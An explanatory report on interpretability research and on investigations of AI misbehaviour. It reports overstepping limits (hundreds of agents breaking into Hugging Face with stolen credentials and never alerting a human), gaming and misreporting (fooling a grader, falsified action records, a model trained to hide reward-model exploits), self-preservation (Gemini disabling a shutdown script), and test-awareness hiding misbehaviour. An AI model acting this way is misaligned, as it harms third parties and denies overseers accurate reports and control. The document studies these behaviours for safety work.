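Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tried them on practical tasks. One was building probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag, for example, harmful requests. The team predicted that a probe built on a few of the autoencoders' readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than one built on raw activations, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. Kramár and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, and the team cut back its work on the method.

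In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) think they could have found this out much sooner. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations from a few features, but nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error mattered. They still consider autoencoders powerful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. For example, autoencoders revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing. When researchers know what they want to find, the team recommends collecting examples of it and studying those.

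In the same post, published on 1 December 2025, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Under what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, set a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods before elaborate ones. The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, in which the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

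Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which looked like resistance to being switched off. The Google DeepMind team read its chain of thought, without looking inside the model, and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it plainly that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time.

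Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that "this idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out." He adds that models are too messy for interpretability to give the robust guarantees some people want. One reader of the December post objected that important science rarely starts from a plan to be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should work that way, and that more ambitious goals might succeed with time. The negative results are good evidence against relying on sparse autoencoders, but weak evidence about methods nobody had tried, or about neurons, which most of the field had stopped studying directly.

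### The claim that neurons are already clean

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Its most famous example is the cat-and-car neuron. After re-examining it, Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. If so, the neuron always detected a single feature, and researchers had described it at the wrong level.

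Cammarata also withdraws a finding of his own. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a place in Inception v1 where the signal for cars spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to be superposition, in which the network stored the car signal in the dog neurons for a later layer to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, which is a serious problem for the old interpretation because it depends on the signal being retrieved. In the example with chess, rain and tax, the two mixed neurons are useful only because a later part of the network computes the three scores from them. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

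Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were interpretable. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with design improvements that others had invented to help deep networks learn, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which divided in the larger networks into neurons for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated things with the same neuron.

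This is a good test and probably the best evidence in the essay, but it concerns image models, and the readable network is not the one that looked tangled. Cammarata also retrained the original design, which still produced messy deep layers. He judged that the least readable neurons he found there had come to respond to related things rather than arbitrary ones. He calls this *recursive generalization* and finds it in language models too. One neuron there first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

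There is an older reason to expect mixed neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common topics, each followed by its own word. If the neuron responds only to topic A, the model gets the next word right on A and has to guess among three words otherwise, so its average surprise is ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and its average surprise is 1 bit. Training would therefore favour the mixed neuron. Cammarata could reply that some topics in real data resemble each other, and that a network short of neurons will pair those. The toy model can't settle this, because its four topics are interchangeable.

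### What the percentages measure

For language models, Cammarata relies mainly on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. A neuron in such a model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the two may mean different things, so the audit counts two *neuron poles* for each neuron. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

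These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to 30 passages about the *Titanic*, moderately to 200 about other voyages and steam engines, and faintly to 800 about many other subjects. Someone who reads only the top 30 will report one job. Someone who reads the top 230 may report two related jobs or one broader job, and someone who reads them all may give up on identifying a job. Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron behaves somewhat like this, responding more weakly to voyages in general and other technologies of the period. He says the share of neurons with one job also depends on what a researcher counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two.

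Errors in the tools can also make a model's parts look more arbitrary than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the text before each activation. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but says he put one back because early readers felt lost without it.

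Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if they have little effect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire paper co-authored by Cammarata. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's average error in predicting text by 2.9%. They call the effect on the model's abilities modest, and it probably is, but Bushnaq's warning applies here too, because a small rise in this error can correspond to a lot of lost training. They also found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, so the paper's descriptions are most reliable for a small fraction of what each neuron does.

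Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test fairly easy. Anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can separate a passage about Denver from one picked at random, and a harder test would use passages about Utah. In a stricter check, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The paper is more cautious than the essay's title, stating that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and that a neuron's important activations usually fall into a small number of roles, not always one.

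Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### A list of parts and an account of the whole

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic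 picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda thought the essay used the word "readable" too loosely.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can be reconciled because they are percentages of different things. Cammarata counts the parts that a person can label. Hilton is talking about how the model works, and there is no agreed way to measure that, so his figure is best read as "almost nothing".

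Knowing what individual neurons in the bank's model respond to isn't enough to know how it treats applicants. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for a certain postcode, another has an activation of 1 for late payments, and both are 0 otherwise. A third neuron, which triggers a refusal whenever it is above zero, adds the two activations and subtracts 1.5. The postcode then counts only against applicants who have paid late. If the third neuron instead subtracts the late-payment activation from the postcode activation, the postcode counts only against applicants who have always paid on time. The first two neurons have the same labels in both cases, so an auditor who had only those labels couldn't tell which customers the bank was treating unfairly.

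With three neurons, the auditor can look up the weights. But a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and many effects will depend on more than two neurons at once. Neurons are also only part of a language model, which has separate machinery, called attention, for moving information from one word to another. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far. Even the 3% of poles left unlabelled could be important. In a model with a million neurons, there would be 60,000 of them, and a safety researcher can't assume that the dangerous poles are among those already labelled.

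Hilton's colleague Michael Winer describes a more demanding standard for understanding a model in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He hopes to follow a model's structure as training adds it, and to use that structure to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically. The calculation would have to cover even failures that have never turned up in a test. A complete set of labels wouldn't be enough to calculate this. Hilton's low figure is easier to understand by this standard, though most uses of AI require far less.

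Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still dispute what it does and why, as Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. Henry is still hopeful, because an unfinished science is different from a black box. That seems fair, and an AI model is much easier to experiment on than a worm. But researchers have had forty years to study the worm, while companies replace their AI models within months.

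### Neurons put to work

If Google DeepMind's team is right about method, whether neurons help with real tasks matters more than the dispute over what counts as readable. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published two studies on this on 23 November 2026, while working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's). An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two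 unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one job. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons have to do with related concepts. So a fact can be spread over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, and researchers may still be able to trace it.

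The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons in open models were useful for safety tasks. An AI agent or a simple search picked out relevant neurons using their descriptions, their effects and the texts that activated them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. These results are roughly the same as those for sparse autoencoders, but neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training.

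Neurons were also useful for comparing models. Shone and Dunlap took models that researchers had trained to misbehave, for instance with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before that training, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a developer who relied only on the model's answers might have believed it was gone. Neither result required a complete account of the model, because in each case Shone and Dunlap had an earlier version to compare it with and a specific question to answer.

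### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had pursued a complete account of how neural networks work for longer than most. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how the company's interpretability team changed course over the previous year. The team's main aim had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at levels other than the single component, and one of its newer tools turns activations directly into English sentences.

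Lindsey's reasons differ from those of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had concluded that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. Lindsey emphasises how urgent other work has become. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who read only the outputs and the chain of thought may miss more problems, so somebody has to inspect the activations. Lindsey's team also wants to predict how particular kinds of training will affect a model's behaviour. And AI systems, including Anthropic's own Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Lindsey says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, or on what in its situation drove the decision.

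## Explanations written by AI, and tests of whether explanations are true

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into English. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features that people still have to name, while the natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs about what the model is representing at a particular word. Anyone can read these paragraphs, but checking whether they are true is much harder.

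### How one model describes another

The method, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) set out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The *target* is the model that researchers want to explain. They give it some text and record its activations at one word, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
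2. The *verbalizer* receives this list of numbers and writes an explanation in English.
3. The *reconstructor* receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the list.

Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer. The verbalizer has no correct explanations to learn from, because nobody knows what the activations mean.

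A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given activations as input, so the researchers first train it on guesses written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, without the activations, and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the guesses.

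The score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activations would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The system scores about 0.3 or 0.4 after preparation alone, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after full training. So even the best explanations lose about a fifth of the variation in the activations.

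### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

Suppose the bank's model has a pattern of activations for late payments, and the verbalizer writes "the applicant is a dentist" whenever that pattern occurs. If it does this consistently, the reconstructor will learn to rebuild the late-payment pattern perfectly from the word "dentist". Training on the score doesn't encourage a correction, because a true explanation would score no higher.

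*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. A text can contain enough information to identify the activations without describing them correctly, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. Reconstruction tests only whether the text identifies the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that nothing in the training objective forces explanations to be accurate, or even readable. In some early runs without the preparation, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To look for hidden codes in their finished systems, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the information is in the meaning of the words rather than in their spelling or order. But the test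 wouldn't catch the dentist example, because the word would keep its meaning in French.

Independent researchers tested whether a system could score well while giving false explanations, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They told Claude to write false guesses to prepare the system, then trained it as usual to reconstruct activations. It scored 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a system prepared with honest guesses, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true, compared with 7.6% for the other system. Before the reconstruction training, 21% of the other system's claims had been true, so the training made it less accurate.

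The same researchers found that training does remove some kinds of useless text. When every preparatory guess ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps, because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that varied with the activations survived, because they can be useful to the reconstructor. Another likely reason for the high score is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the last word seems to matter most. A system trained on that paragraph alone scored 0.67.

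Bigger models' explanations are more accurate, but not accurate enough to be taken literally. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about specific details. Explanations can even include invented quotations. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text.

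Most false claims in the explanations are at least related to the subject, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for recurring themes. This is sensible, but they could show that recurring claims are more reliable only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. There is no comparable error rate for claims about a model's reasoning, which are the claims people want the tool for.

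Researchers have started to work on the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbalizer against the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation, rather than just one. This limited the growth of invented claims without making the explanations less informative. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges separately whether each claim in an explanation is true of the activation. It does not assess what the model then does with that activation, so a claim that the bank's model is representing a postcode could be judged true even if the postcode has no effect on the decision.

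### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

The best evidence for the tool comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found training data that matched this description.

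In another case, the researchers asked the model to do a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. They also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to mislead. A separate technique, which traces how features affect a particular output, supported the claim about the precomputed answer.

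The explanations also suggested that the model suspected it was being tested far more often than its written output showed, for instance on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark.

Researchers can test an explanation by editing it. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then took the explanation at that line, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations made odd answers much more common. Because the edit didn't mention any particular answer, this is decent evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public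 service.

Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. The model was trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the programs that score models during training. It then learned to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the objective behind all the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools.

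That is a real improvement, but an auditor that misses the motive at least 85% of the time can't show that a model has no hidden motive. When the auditor could also search the documents that contained the fictional study, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder didn't help.

Other researchers have had some success with similar tasks. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had a verbalizer describe how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether explanations reveal that a model knows it is making something up. The researchers gave a Qwen model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where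 it invented a result. An AI judge then searched the explanations for phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied so much between training runs that the paper doesn't use the test to compare versions of the method.

### Changing an unspoken step

To name the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, most people would first think of France, even if they never said it. Language models also seem to use such unspoken steps. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presented the Jacobian lens, a method for finding them.

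For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say the word, either immediately or later. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation would affect the score of every word, then average the results over a thousand texts. (A Jacobian is a table of such effects.) They take an average because some effects are specific to particular texts. In an article about Wimbledon, a pattern for strawberries might make "tennis" more likely, but in most texts it wouldn't. When researchers apply the lens to new activations, it gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say.

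In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activations alone. The answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps in other prompts:

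| Task | Swap | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Currency of France | France → China | euro | yuan |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |

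Finding "spider" in the list would only have shown a correlation, because the pattern might accompany the computation without affecting it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a scoreboard, which shows the state of a game but doesn't change the game when edited. Editing the spider pattern did change the answer, so something later in the model was using it.

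In the last two rows of the table, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often for both kinds of task, so someone who only read the lens would have thought it played the same part in each. The swap showed that the model used this pattern to choose an author but not to keep writing in Spanish.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the spider pattern already contains a bit of "8", in which case swapping it would just swap in a new answer. Swapping the middle step had its effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the middle step before it had an answer.

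The lens doesn't always work. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The basic version covers only concepts that are a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary. Even a successful swap shows only that a pattern can change the answer. The model might have a second route to the same answer that the swap didn't reveal.

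### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions. These spots matched by chance, because the analysis tested so many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

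*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that AI researchers have a similar problem. It reviews work in which most of the common methods, not just sparse autoencoders, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its own example, the researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and fed it film reviews. A probe trained on the activations did better than chance at telling whether a review was positive.

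Even a network that transforms its input at random produces different activations for a review containing "awful" than for one containing "superb", and a probe can learn to tell those activations apart. So a successful probe on a trained network doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment in training.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

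*p* = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. A small *p* means a random network would rarely give such a good result. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can run on fairly little compute.

The researchers tried this on three standard findings, and the test rejected some results but not all. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews better than guessing would, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third finding, that a small language model represents where places are on the map, held up in the final layers, though much of the geographical information was already present in the numbers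 that the model starts from for each word.

The paper also asks researchers to say exactly which question an explanation answers and how uncertain the explanation is. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. Anthropic's researchers mostly used their autoencoder to produce hypotheses, then looked for other evidence.

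### Many explanations of one small network

Comparing a trained network with random ones can't help when the trained network has several good explanations that contradict one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

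There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that both inputs aren't 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either. An explanation of the network should include which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

The researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for neurons that behaved like the methods' steps when they intervened on those neurons. Both methods fitted perfectly, in 159 arrangements altogether.

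A simpler case from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this happens. Suppose two neurons in the bank's model both detect late payments, and the model refuses a loan if either is active. An auditor who switches off the first neuron finds that the model's decisions don't change and concludes that the second neuron causes the refusals. Another auditor switches off the second and concludes the opposite. They could resolve the disagreement by switching on each neuron separately for an applicant who has always paid on time. Either neuron alone would cause a refusal, which would show that both affect the decision. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiments would rule out all but one explanation.

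These results come from toy networks, and it isn't clear how far they apply to language models. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, larger networks had more explanations, while networks that had to learn several tasks had fewer. Language models are very large and learn many tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on them.

Whether rival explanations matter depends on what people want to do with them. Physicists have two standard formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. The bank's auditors could do the same if their explanations made the same predictions about every applicant the bank might ever have. If the predictions match only for past applicants, one explanation may be wrong about the next applicant, and the auditors can't tell which until they find a case where the predictions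 differ.

### Understanding a model, or trusting a second one

Someone who reads an autoencoder's explanation of a model is relying on another model, the verbalizer that wrote it, which people understand no better than the model being explained. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the method brings back the problem it was supposed to solve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box". They can't tell which part of an activation led it to write a given sentence, and it might add inferences of its own. Training a second verbalizer to explain the first would lead to the same problem with the second.

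On this view, the reader has only the verbalizer's explanations to rely on, and these are often wrong about details. They also aren't independent evidence, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and may share its blind spots. A model with a secret trigger, for example, may be unable to describe the trigger, and its copy may be unable to as well.

The opposing view is that people often learn things from sources whose workings they don't understand. A traveller who asks for directions through an interpreter can tell that the translation was good enough by arriving at the station, without knowing anything about the interpreter's brain. In the case of the Russian replies, the explanations led researchers to suspect a certain kind of error in the training data, which they then found. After that, their understanding no longer depended on the verbalizer, because anyone could look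 at the mismatched prompts and responses.

The second view seems right about that case, and the first seems right when nobody can make such a check. An explanation can give people understanding if it leads them to something they can examine for themselves, such as a faulty file or an answer that changes after a swap. If it is only a claim that a model felt suspicious or meant to deceive, and no experiment has tested that claim, the reader is trusting the verbalizer.

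Independent checks are harder because the verbalizer writes several hundred words for each word it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover whole transcripts of more than about ten thousand words. Few people would read that much output, so other models read it. In the test with the misbehaving Haiku, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the explanations and wrote a report, and Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether the report was right. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions to Opus until its verdicts matched theirs. Someone who knows only the final success rate is therefore relying on three AI models from the same company and on the researchers' check of those 22 reports.

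## What investigators could explain about AI agents in real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on their hacking skills when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Investigators trying to work out why had so much to read that they gave most of it to AI models.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days there over three visits.

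### What the records contained

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared system.

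METR worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. From these, METR established that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

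METR nearly had to work with only the first 285 or so transcripts, which came from a search for signs of the break-in. When METR looked in this set for the writers of 15 messages about the attack, it found only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then ran a larger check and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited METR back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board.

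This time METR matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its collection, though a few of the matches were only probable. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the collection, there would be only about a 4% chance that a sample of 100 included at most one of them. So METR probably had nearly all the agents that wrote on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps and some agents also communicated elsewhere.

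In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes that this was far from what she had expected. She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and assumed the description was a garbled account of something more ordinary.

### How METR inferred a motive

OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR explained the break-in differently. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and so expected a grader to check *how* they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the grader worked.

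As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the grading check the agents were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Someone with only a log of the agents' actions would have had great trouble working out why they acted as they did. The log would show agents breaking into a company to help with tasks whose answers they already knew. The chain of thought shows the false belief that explains the break-in.

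To see how common each motive was, METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
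| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. The sample also comes from a single hour, and the agents that started the attack may have had different reasons from those that joined once it was going well.

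The agents' behaviour also supports the explanation. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, which makes sense only if they thought a grader would penalize this. Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but from which the others might learn something about the grader. An agent trying only to pass its own task would have had little reason to volunteer.

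The agents also knew they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

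### What the records could not settle

In July, METR called for investigations into what "motives" drive agents to misbehave and how training and deployment produce those motives. Its August investigation covered only the motives themselves. Under the terms it agreed with OpenAI, METR could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of their behaviour, but METR could not follow this up.

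METR also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This ruled out the most useful test, in which investigators could have given new copies of the model the same tasks in a sealed environment, told half of them that nobody would check how they got the flag, and compared the two groups. If the copies told this had ignored the grader and simply submitted their flags, METR's explanation would have been much stronger. Without this test, the explanation rests on what the agents wrote and how well that fits what they did.

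METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

METR also relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words). It used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to do this. The same model made up about 5% of the attackers. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. It once missed a large amount of data while making a figure, and another time invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

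It also tended to take the attackers' side. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but says it might have missed a lie.

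The transcripts were also not fully reliable, because agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions in about 7% of them. Every case METR found was an obvious, small-scale test. It saw no sign of subtler or more extensive falsification but can't rule it out.

### A company's own investigation and an outsider's

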